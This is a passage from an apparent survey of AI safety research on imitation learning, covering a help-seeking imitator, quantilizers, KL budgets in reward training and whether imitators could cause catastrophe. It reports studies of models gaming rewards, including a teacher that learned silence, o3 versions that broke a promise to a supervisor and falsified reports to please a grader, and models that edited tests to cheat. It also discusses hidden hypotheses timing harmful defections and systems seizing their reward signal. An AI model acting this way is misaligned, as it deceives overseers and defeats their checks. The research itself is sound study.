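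The imitator was very cautious in these runs. After 1,000 steps of one run, its leading hypothesis assigned 22% probability to a particular recommendation for the second client. The imitator used 11% instead, because another hypothesis still in the top set assigned that figure, although it was about four million times less likely than the leading one.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems use three more symbols. Write w for the prior weight of the true hypothesis, |A| for the number of available actions and θₜ for the probability of a query at step t. The same large number appears in most of the results:

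S = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

**Theorem 1** limits how often the imitator asks for help. The expected sum of θₜ³ over infinitely many steps is at most S. The terms must shrink towards zero for the sum to stay within that limit, so queries become rare, though they may never stop. For example, if θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the demonstrator would still get about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

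By **Theorem 2**, the true hypothesis stays in the top set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. It can leave only if its weight falls below α. The expected reciprocal of its weight never rises as evidence comes in, so the chance that the reciprocal ever grows by a factor of w/α is at most α/w. For the travel agency, this bound is about 5 in a billion. The remaining theorems apply only if the true hypothesis stays in the top set.

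The imitator's own choices approach the demonstrator's (Theorem 3). If we add up the gaps between their probabilities for each action at a given step and cube the total, the expected sum of these cubes over all steps is at most S/(1 − α/w).

Theorem 4 bounds the reverse KL divergence, KL(imitator‖demonstrator), between the imitator's whole history and the demonstrator's. This divergence grows no faster than t^(2/3) in the number of steps t, so the divergence per step goes to zero. Next-token training minimizes the opposite direction, KL(demonstrator‖imitator).

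**Theorem 5** is the result about unlikely events. Let p be the probability that some bad event would happen within t steps if the demonstrator chose every action. The probability that it happens with the imitator running, while the truth stays in the top set, is at most

t²S / [ ln(t²S / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) S^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3)) ]³.

The bound goes to zero as p does, but very slowly, because p appears only inside logarithms.

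Theorems 4 and 5 also assume that the setting is *fair*, meaning that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. The setting is not fair if, for example, a client would accept a recommendation from a person but reject the same one from a machine.

### What the bounds amount to in numbers

For the travel agency there are 17 actions: 16 possible recommendations and doing nothing, which is what the demonstrator does when nobody asks. With equal prior weights, S is 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12), or about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Each θₜ³ is at most 1, so over 32,768 steps their sum can't exceed 32,768 whatever the imitator does. Theorem 1 therefore gives no useful limit on querying in a run of this length, although the demonstrator handled fewer than 500 requests on average.

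Theorem 5 is also weak on a much smaller problem. With two actions, α = 0.01, w = 0.1 and t = 100, S is about 5 × 10⁸. To get the bound down to 1%, the bad event must have a probability of about e^(−79,600) under the demonstrator, which is a decimal point followed by more than 34,000 zeros. If the event is instead as unlikely under the demonstrator as a fair coin coming up heads 100 times in a row, about 10⁻³⁰, the theorem's upper limit on its probability under the imitator is about 8 million, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

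The 1% from Theorem 5 applies only if the truth stays in the top set. With these settings, Theorem 2 allows a 10% chance that it leaves at some point. Reducing α to 0.001 would lower that chance to 1%, but the event would then need a probability of about e^(−796,000).

A cruder argument gives a much tighter bound here. Since θ is at most 1, the imitator at most doubles the demonstrator's probability for any action. Over 100 steps, it multiplies the probability of any event by at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, as long as the truth stays in the top set. An event with a probability of 8 × 10⁻³³ under the demonstrator then has at most a 1% chance. With these settings, Theorem 5 improves on this bound only after about 150 billion steps. The multiplier is also much smaller when queries are rare. If the query probabilities over some period add up to 5, it is at most e⁵, or about 150.

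The proofs seem much weaker than the algorithm. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α³ "unfortunate" and don't know whether it can be improved. In the discussion of Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 forum post that presented the work, Christiano asked for a stronger guarantee, that the chance of catastrophe would be at most 1 + ε times the demonstrator's, for a small ε. Cohen hadn't proved this but thought the imitator could achieve it, and he was 75% confident that the weakness lay in his proof and not in the algorithm.

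### Having the right hypothesis and choosing α

All five theorems assume realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's exact policy is on the list. The list could contain every computer program that produces a policy, with shorter programs getting more weight. If it contains only programs whose running time grows in proportion to the length of their input, a computer could carry out the whole procedure, but it would take impractically long.

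Cohen argued in the post that realizability is less of a problem for an imitator than for a system that has to model the whole world, because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski disagreed in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). As a deliberate underestimate, Demski supposed that a human brain has 100 neurons with 10 meaningful settings each, which gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible brains. An imitator that had to run a hypothesis for each would need 10¹⁰⁰ times the brain's computing power. If the imitator's list of hypotheses doesn't include an exact copy of the person, a worse hypothesis might predict well by chance often enough to push the best one out of the top set. Cohen and colleagues accept that an exact match is often infeasible. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid a bad event if the closest hypothesis on the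 list gave the event a low probability, but they haven't proved it.

Choosing α is difficult even when the truth is on the list. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting it a few orders of magnitude below w, but nobody knows w, and they have no general advice on estimating it. Because α has to shrink along with w, the bound S grows roughly as 1/w⁴, so halving w makes S about 16 times larger.

Koen Holtman, a commenter on the post, constructed a case that shows how the imitator can fail when α is too large. Ten billion hypotheses have equal weight, and only one is true. The others behave exactly like the demonstrator until she is distracted, then choose an action that kills her. With α = 10⁻⁴, only 10,000 hypotheses fit into the top set, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. When the demonstrator is distracted, the top set almost certainly agrees on the fatal action,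 and the imitator takes it without a query. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the top set includes every hypothesis. The true one disagrees with the others, so the fatal action gets probability zero. Theorem 2 is consistent with both results, since its lower bound on the probability of keeping the true hypothesis is below zero for the larger α.

Holtman noticed that, after this failure, the imitator would keep querying the dead demonstrator and treat her silence as a decision to do nothing. It would then settle on hypotheses in which she does nothing from that point on. The mathematics assumes that a demonstrator is always there to answer.

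Cohen and colleagues suggest that starting with a period of continuous demonstration could make w less of a problem. If each of her actions ruled out half of the remaining weight, about 19 actions would raise the weight on the true hypothesis from 1 in 531,441 to nearly 1. This doesn't work if most hypotheses agree with her throughout that period, as in Holtman's example.

### How many queries the imitator needs

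In the same discussion, Christiano described a situation in which the imitator has to query at nearly every step. There are N equally likely hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one decision, not known in advance, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the true one disagrees. At each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which are correct. Because one hypothesis disagrees with all the others every time, the imitator can't tell whether that hypothesis is the true one, so it has to query.

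Cohen replied that queries would gradually eliminate some of the false hypotheses, but agreed that the number of queries can grow in proportion to 1/w. The error of an ideal predictor that averages over all its hypotheses usually grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. For a detailed model of a person, Christiano thought w would probably be less than 2^(−10¹⁴). At that value, the base-2 logarithm of 1/w is 100 trillion, while 1/w itself has about 30 trillion digits.

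Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI safety, outlined an algorithm that can do much better. It assumes the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The designers know the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, so they discard any hypothesis with less. They also know the harmful hypotheses have a combined weight of at most ε. At each step, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if the other is zero, it takes the action with the larger total. Otherwise it queries the demonstrator.

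If ε is 0.05 and the totals are 0.6 for action 0 and 0.3 for action 1, the imitator takes action 0. Even if every harmful hypothesis supports action 0, the harmless ones still favour it by at least 0.25. If the totals are 0.47 and 0.45, harmful hypotheses could account for action 0's lead, so the imitator asks for help.

Kosoy estimated that this takes on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries. While the total weight of the surviving hypotheses is well above ε, each query eliminates about half of it. Once the total is close to ε, each query still eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, and only about ε/δ of those can remain. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, the first term is about 10 and the second is 1,000, whereas 1/δ is a million.

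Christiano agreed that this settled the question for demonstrators whose choices don't involve chance. When choices do involve chance, he expected something like ε²/δ² queries, or a million in the example, because harmful hypotheses could then act through many small shifts in probability.

Whether either number is practical depends on how much more weight the harmful hypotheses have than the true one. Christiano was worried about hypotheses that contain a planner with goals of its own, which would predict the demonstrator well until a wrong prediction could do the most damage. He wouldn't be surprised if a faithful model that takes a trillion bits to describe were 100 bits longer than the shortest harmful one. Since each extra bit halves the prior weight, ε/δ would then be at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and nobody could answer that many queries.

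Cohen's best guess was that the harmful model would be longer, because it has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to do something else. Christiano replied that one part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, since a short program might generate a simulation of a person that would take far more space to write out. He added that if Cohen were right about length, developers could use the shortest model that fits and wouldn't need the queries. Cohen said this was his main view, and he worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

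Cohen also argued that a large ratio might not lead to many queries. If a thousand harmful hypotheses all act at the same step, one query exposes them all. They can exhaust the demonstrator only by acting at different steps, and a hypothesis that failed early would help the others but not itself. Christiano thought they would spread out for their own benefit, because a capable planner wouldn't act when a query was almost certain if it could act when one was less likely. He argued that if developers can make a billion queries and face a billion such hypotheses, they should expect at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity would cause. Both arguments assume very sophisticated hypotheses, and neither Cohen nor Christiano had a proof.

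### When a query does harm

A query can itself be dangerous. Demski accepted that harmful hypotheses can't determine the imitator's action while a good one is in the top set, but their disagreement can still determine when it has to query. Demski's example is a self-driving car that asks for help during an emergency manoeuvre. A harmful hypothesis might also trigger a query when the demonstrator is likely to give a poor answer. Demski considered this the most serious problem with the approach. Theorems 4 and 5 don't address it, because under the fairness condition, handing over a decision has no effect of its own.

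Theorem 1 limits the total amount of querying but not when it happens, so developers can't avoid the problem by keeping the imitator somewhere safe until it has finished learning. If the hypotheses include all programs up to some length, one may match the demonstrator until an extraordinarily long calculation ends, and then disagree. Demski pointed out that the wait can be longer than any computable formula could predict, so somebody has to be available to answer queries indefinitely.

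Christiano raised a related worry that if something unusual made many such systems stop and ask for help at the same moment, the people responsible might not be able to answer in time.

### From ideal reasoning to neural networks

Cohen claimed only to have solved the problem for an ideal reasoner that keeps track of every hypothesis. In the same discussion, Hubinger pointed out that neural-network training usually finds one model that performs well rather than a ranked list of alternatives. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and querying a person when the networks disagree. But such networks tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement within the top set. Running 100 networks also takes about 100 times as much computing power as running one.

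Asking for help when models disagree has worked in simpler settings. In a 2019 experiment, Menda and others found that an imitator was more robust when it deferred to its demonstrator whenever a group of models disagreed enough. In this and the other experiments that Cohen and colleagues cite, the task could restart after a failure, so the experiments don't test the case the theorems address, in which the task can't restart.

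### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In later work on asking for help, the agent tests whether a situation resembles earlier ones instead of weighing hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a *mentor*, who plays the same role as the demonstrator. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances close to the mentor's. It never sees the chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

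They first proved that this is impossible in general. If the agent asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps, then in the worst case its chance of catastrophe approaches certainty as the task gets longer, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and picks the safe action in each one independently, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 100 queries. Suppose also that L, the limit on how fast the risk can change between situations, is 1, and that the risk changes as fast as this allows. The agent guesses wrong about half the time, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per wrong guess, so its chance of getting through all the steps without a catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

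The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes aren't catastrophic. Success also requires *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The added risk can be at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

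The agent runs a standard learning algorithm, which proposes an action at each step. If the mentor has already taken that action in a situation close enough to the current one, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much each mistake can add to the risk of catastrophe. If L is 1, the distance limit is 0.001 and the agent makes 20 mistakes, its chance of catastrophe is at most 2 percentage points higher than the mentor's. As the task gets longer, both this extra risk and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero.

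In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, in a world with irreversible actions, infinitely many situations and no resets. They proved that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become rare, which they believe is the first guarantee of this kind. Kosoy's earlier method (2019) could do better than its mentor if the mentor was always safe and sometimes took the best action, but it relied on a finite number of situations and hypotheses.

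In the 2025 result, the upper limit on the number of queries grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of values needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the limit over a million steps is a query on about 3% of steps if n is 1, 53% if n is 10 and 93% if n is 100. The agent may need far fewer, but a camera image alone has thousands of values, so the guarantee is useful only with a very compact description of each situation.

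The distance check's main advantage over Cohen's approach is that it avoids calculating weights for an enormous list of hypotheses. But somebody has to find a measure of distance that reflects danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot. The two spots usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place the X-rays far apart. Computer commands have many such jumps, since changing one character can turn a harmless command into one that erases a disk.

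All of these guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is, and some tasks have no suitable mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it may be better not to use AI for those tasks. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers an agent that has nobody to ask and must learn when to abstain from acting. Abstaining is a sensible fallback where doing nothing is safe, but it wouldn't help the car in Demski's example.

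## Allowing some optimization while staying close to an imitated policy

An imitator that defers to its demonstrator on hard decisions can't do the job much better than the demonstrator. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* to get better results than imitation without the risks of full maximization. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions a trusted policy might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

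### Choosing from the best few percent

A quantilizer needs a score and a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks among them in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the person. As q gets closer to 0, it approaches a maximizer that can use only actions the person might take.

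Suppose a person who wants to make money on the stock market buys an index fund 90% of the time and researches individual companies nearly all the rest of the time. One time in a million, she makes a fortune by crashing the market. If the score counts only profit, a maximizer crashes the market every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses at random from the most profitable 1% of her behaviour. The crash makes up one ten-thousandth of that 1% and research makes up the rest, so the quantilizer crashes the market one time in 10,000. With q = 0.1, it crashes the market one time in 100,000 and still researches companies the rest of the time. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes a crash ten times as likely and changes little else in this example.

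A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Expected harm of any kind, including kinds the designers never thought of, can therefore grow by at most a factor of 1/q. Taylor also proved that no other system with this guarantee gets a higher expected score. A guarantee against every kind of harm has to cover the case in which a single action does all the damage, so it must stop every action from becoming more than 1/q times as likely. Within that limit, a system gets the highest expected score by making the top-scoring actions 1/q times as likely and dropping the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

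Quantilizing also deals with an old objection to systems that settle for a good-enough result, which is that they might build a maximizer to get that result, since that would work very well. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the person whose behavior it starts from would hardly ever do it.

If engineers can sample from the base distribution, they can easily build a rough quantilizer. For example, they could have a model write 10,000 plans, score them all, and pick one at random from the best 100.

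### Where the guarantee runs out

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples. But the heap has to be mostly good, and it isn't clear where a mostly safe distribution of actions would come from. If the imitated person has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the guarantee for q = 0.01 allows the quantilizer to cause one every time.

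Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. A system that picks from the top half of its options 20 times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions about a million times as likely as before. Taylor gave the example of a program that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin flip as its base distribution. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. A trading program could choose its trades so that the record is the code of a dangerous AI. Each trade would be at most twice as likely as under the coin flip, but the whole sequence would become certain instead of practically impossible. Taylor didn't expect a quantilizer to do this, since it would still choose at random. She used the example to show that limiting each choice separately isn't enough, because harm can depend on how the choices fit together. Quantilizing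 whole plans limits the increase in any plan's probability to a factor of 1/q, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

The bound on harm may also be less useful than it sounds. Suppose half of a doctor's usual prescriptions each do 1,000 units of good that the score doesn't measure, and the other half each do 1,000 units of unmeasured harm. These effects average to zero, so the doctor looks harmless. If the score happens to favour the harmful half, a quantilizer does 1,000 units of harm every time. This is within the bound, because the doctor's expected harm was already 500 units, but the quantilizer no longer makes the good prescriptions that offset the harm.

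*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) worked out when this can happen. If the good that the score leaves unmeasured has an upper limit, a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance. If the unmeasured part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only an exact imitator has any guarantee. If the unmeasured harm is limited but the unmeasured good is not, either plain imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

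Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In a pinball game, a player could run up points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. A car was rewarded for being further to the right when it was meant to reach a finish line, and a one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward when it was meant to hop along. The quantilizers learned by behaviour cloning from the best-scoring human demonstrations. They outperformed reward-trained systems on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, even though pinball was the only task covered by the theoretical guarantee. They had only a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, and copied the best of them imperfectly.

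Google DeepMind considered this kind of limit in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) but didn't expect its safety benefits to justify making a system worse at planning and acting in general. It was more hopeful about limiting how far ahead training rewards a system for planning.

### Reward training as conditioning

Developers of language-model assistants combine imitation and optimization in a different way, through the penalty they usually add to reward training for moving too far from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explained what the penalty does. Without it, the best policy is to write only the highest-scoring text, again and again, even if the reward describes people's preferences perfectly. With it, training maximizes

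average reward − β · KL(trained model‖base model),

where β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the base model. The policy that does best on this objective gives each text x the probability

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z,

where π₀(x) is the base model's probability for the text, r(x) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one step. The objective can be rewritten as β · ln Z − β · KL(trained model‖π\*), and since Z doesn't depend on the trained model, the objective is highest when the trained model equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for agents, with a whole sequence of states in place of a text.

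The formula for π\* is Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose a base model answers complaints politely 10% of the time and curtly the other 90%. Polite replies satisfy 80% of customers and curt ones 20%. If the reward is the logarithm of the chance that the customer is satisfied, and β is 1, the ideal trained model is polite about 31% of the time. Someone could get the same mix of replies without training by sending out the base model's replies and keeping only those that satisfied a customer.

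If training worked this way, much of the safety argument for imitation would still hold, because the trained model would write what people write when their writing turns out well. But Korbak and colleagues pointed out that the reward is only a proxy. Models can learn to exploit errors in it, and in two well-known projects the people who compared texts agreed with one another only about 70% of the time.

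Janus, who described language models as simulators, agreed that the result fits that view but pointed out that developers' penalties are far too small for it to apply. Janus cited a paper by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that used a penalty of 0.001. This amounts to updating on the same evidence 1,000 times. Suppose polite replies satisfy customers only 1% more often than curt ones, say 80.8% of the time against 80%. The ideal model's share of polite replies would rise from 10% to 10.1% with β = 1, but to 99.96% with β = 0.001.

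Janus added that developers stop training long before the model reaches this ideal policy, so the final policy also depends on the path training took. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a chosen KL distance. At the same distance, the penalty can increase the measured reward without producing more of what people wanted.

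### What a KL budget allows

Developers who stop optimizing at a fixed distance from the base model are limiting how many nats the model can depart from it. A quantilizer's distance from its base is exactly ln(1/q), or about 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. But a limit of 4.6 nats protects much less well than a quantilizer, because it restricts the average departure and not the departure for each action. The quantilizer can raise the chance of the one-in-a-million market crash to at most one in 10,000, while a system restricted only by the 4.6-nat limit can raise it to about 38%.

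Making an event of probability p certain takes ln(1/p) nats of divergence from the imitated policy. With 10 nats, a system can do this for an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and with 20 nats, about 1 in 485 million. A limit of 20 nats on a text of 1,000 tokens averages only 0.02 per token, but the system can use nearly all of it in the first few tokens.

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) pointed out another problem with the budget. Developers want the trained system to stay close to the people they trust, but they can only measure its distance from a model of those people. Imitation training makes KL(person‖imitator) small and the budget keeps KL(system‖imitator) small, but neither limits KL(system‖person).

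Their example has only two possible actions, like the commuter's fork. If the commuter never takes the road to the quarry and the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time, KL(person‖imitator) is only 0.005 nats. A reward-trained system that copies the imitator exactly then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from her. At 0.5%, this may not matter much, but training for reward can favor finding such gaps and widening them. If the quarry road earned more reward, the system could take it every time with a divergence from the imitator of ln 200, or 5.3 nats.

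Other ways of measuring distance can be worse. If developers limited the total variation distance to 1%, a system could take the quarry road 1% of the time even if its base model were a perfect copy of the commuter. Cohen and colleagues proved that under such a limit, only the actions that maximize expected reward become more likely. A KL limit at least rules out any action the base model gives a probability of exactly zero.

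### Waiting for something new

A careful imitator hardly ever gives anything a probability of exactly zero. Cohen and colleagues proved their main theorem for a system that maximizes some score U while staying close to an ideal Bayesian predictor. The predictor considers every computer program and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before.

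Any program that predicts the person well has a possible twin that behaves identically until E happens and then starts to maximize U. The twin needs extra code to recognize E, compute U and search for high-scoring actions. If this code takes Δ bits, the twin's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Because E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, so the data have not changed their relative weights. When E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs which predict that the person will begin to maximize U. A system that begins to maximize U then departs from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, over its whole remaining lifetime.

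The theorem gives Δ as

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The constant d covers fixed parts such as the search procedure, and Cohen and colleagues describe it as small. The third term concerns a single number, the score v that the system wants to exceed multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The target v can be anything below the best achievable score, so the system can aim for nearly the maximum.

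The formula does not depend on how decent the person is. If Δ were 100 bits, a budget of 70 nats would be enough, which is less than 0.0001 nats per token over a million later tokens. The system can also imitate the person until E occurs, using almost none of its budget, and keep the rest for afterwards.

Whether this is dangerous depends on what a policy must do to get a nearly maximal score. Cohen and colleagues consider a system that earns rewards in the real world and can recognize that it could take control of its own reward signal. They find it fairly plausible that the only way to get almost the maximum reward permanently is to take control of the signal and stop people from interfering. K(U) is small because a very short program can add up rewards, and policies that take control in this way are the ones a limit most needs to exclude.

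More data, the usual remedy for an inaccurate imitator, helps extremely slowly here. It helps only by using up the simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the arrival of a particular step number as the event. For example, after a billion steps, the next power of two is 2³⁰, and writing the exponent 30 takes 5 bits. After a billion times as many steps, the next power of two is 2⁶⁰, and writing 60 takes 6 bits, so the event is only about one bit harder to describe.

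Like the guarantees for the help-seeking imitator, the theorem assumes a predictor that considers every program, which nobody can run. It also proves only that a high-scoring policy fits within the budget, so a system that searches badly may not find it. But a better imitator of this kind doesn't remove the problem, because the ideal predictor gives some probability to strange possibilities that careful reasoning doesn't rule out. Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers shouldn't try to approximate this predictor if they plan to use the result as a restraint.

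### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral 8x7B. They set up conversations in which the base model wrote a student's lines and a reward-trained version of the same model wrote a teacher's. Another program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

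They first tried a fixed penalty per token, as developers usually do, but couldn't find a setting that worked. A low penalty stopped constraining the system once it found a good enough way to earn reward, and a higher one kept it from learning anything. So they built a version that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained it with a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

The system learned to play a teacher who says nothing, even though an encouraging teacher would have been a good way to get cheerful replies. A silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty turns use very few tokens, so the teacher could collect this score many times. With 20 nats, the system also learned to leave out the blank lines between turns, which made room for more turns.

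The system used most of its KL budget early in the conversation to establish the silence. After a few empty turns, the base model predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total budget the same, the share of empty turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and increased with 20, although the average divergence per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to consider total KL divergence.

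They had another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compare pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat system | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat system | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat system against 20-nat system | 10-nat system, 82.3% | 10-nat system, 85.7% |

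With 10 nats, the system can reliably do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they guessed that the system was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats away from the people behind the training data. This guess fits their argument that an imitator gives too much probability to simple behaviour that people don't show.

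The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the theorem, the high-scoring policy has a short description because "maximize U" is a short instruction. The experiment doesn't test that step, because silence is simple whatever the reward. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the harm was mild, since at worst the teacher probably seemed condescending. Cohen and colleagues said the systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure. They suggested that their argument helps explain an earlier finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which training on a proxy reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it as the model moved further from its base.

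### A base policy that leaves out doubtful actions

They propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the help-seeking one that Cohen and Hutter designed with Nanda. As long as the true hypothesis stays in its top set, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A system's divergence from the person is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting the latter to 10 nats also limits the former to 10 nats. In the quarry example, the imitator gives the quarry road zero probability, so no finite budget allows the system to take it.

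Cohen and colleagues describe the change as going from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". The second rule fully protects only against things the person would never do. If the person had a 2 × 10⁻⁹ chance of causing a disaster, a system with a budget of 20 nats could still make it nearly certain. To keep the disaster rare, the developers would need a much smaller budget or a limit on every action, like the quantilizer's.

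Nobody can run this version yet because the help-seeking imitator is impractical to compute, and Cohen and colleagues leave open the question of how to approximate it. They thought a group of networks might be a step towards an approximation, but were reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the hypothesis that matters. The hypotheses in the top set may also disagree so much that no action fits the budget, in which case the system has to stop and ask a person.

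Keeping a system close to an imitated policy would limit what the system could achieve, even if the method worked perfectly. The system can be rewarded for results that no demonstrator could reach, such as a cure for malaria, but staying close to its demonstrators may rule out the unusual steps needed to find one. Cohen and colleagues accepted this limitation and aimed for a system that is somewhat superhuman and not catastrophic.

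### What longer reward training does

A KL budget limits how far a model moves from the imitated policy, but not in which direction. One worry is that the model will come to aim at satisfying the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers in training. A person who writes helpful code does it for the user or her employer. A model trained for reward might instead learn to write whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards helpful code, nobody could tell the difference from the model's behaviour.

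In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a way to tell whether a model is trying to please the grader or users. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, about what each group prefers. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In a second set, the preferences are swapped. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then compared the code that the two copies wrote. If the style follows the grader's stated preference, the model is trying to please the grader. The documents have to mention both groups, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it and adopt the style to please them.

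They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one run of reward training without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. When the grader was not part of the conflict, the results changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on some sets of tasks and weak or mixed on others.

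In a more serious test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. According to the documents given to one copy of the model, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. According to the other copy's documents, the reverse is true.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
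|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary test could have made the extra training look like an improvement. The gap between the two copies also widened on a second task, which pressured the model to falsify reports.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than editing tests.

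The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The fake documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although that would not easily explain why later versions responded so differently from earlier ones. The measure shows which preferences a model responds to, not its KL divergence from the base model, so it remains unclear whether a tighter KL limit would have prevented the change.

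## Whether an accurate imitator of humans could cause a catastrophe

Keeping a system close to an imitated policy helps only if that policy is safe. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced system would probably not cause human extinction if its developers trained it only to imitate people. They also answer six opposing arguments, most of which describe a process inside the imitator that comes to steer the imitator's behaviour towards the process's own goals.

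### Nobody has taken over the world

Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would be a terrible copy of a person on both counts, and easy to tell from one. Because training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts this outcome should have to defend every step leading to it.

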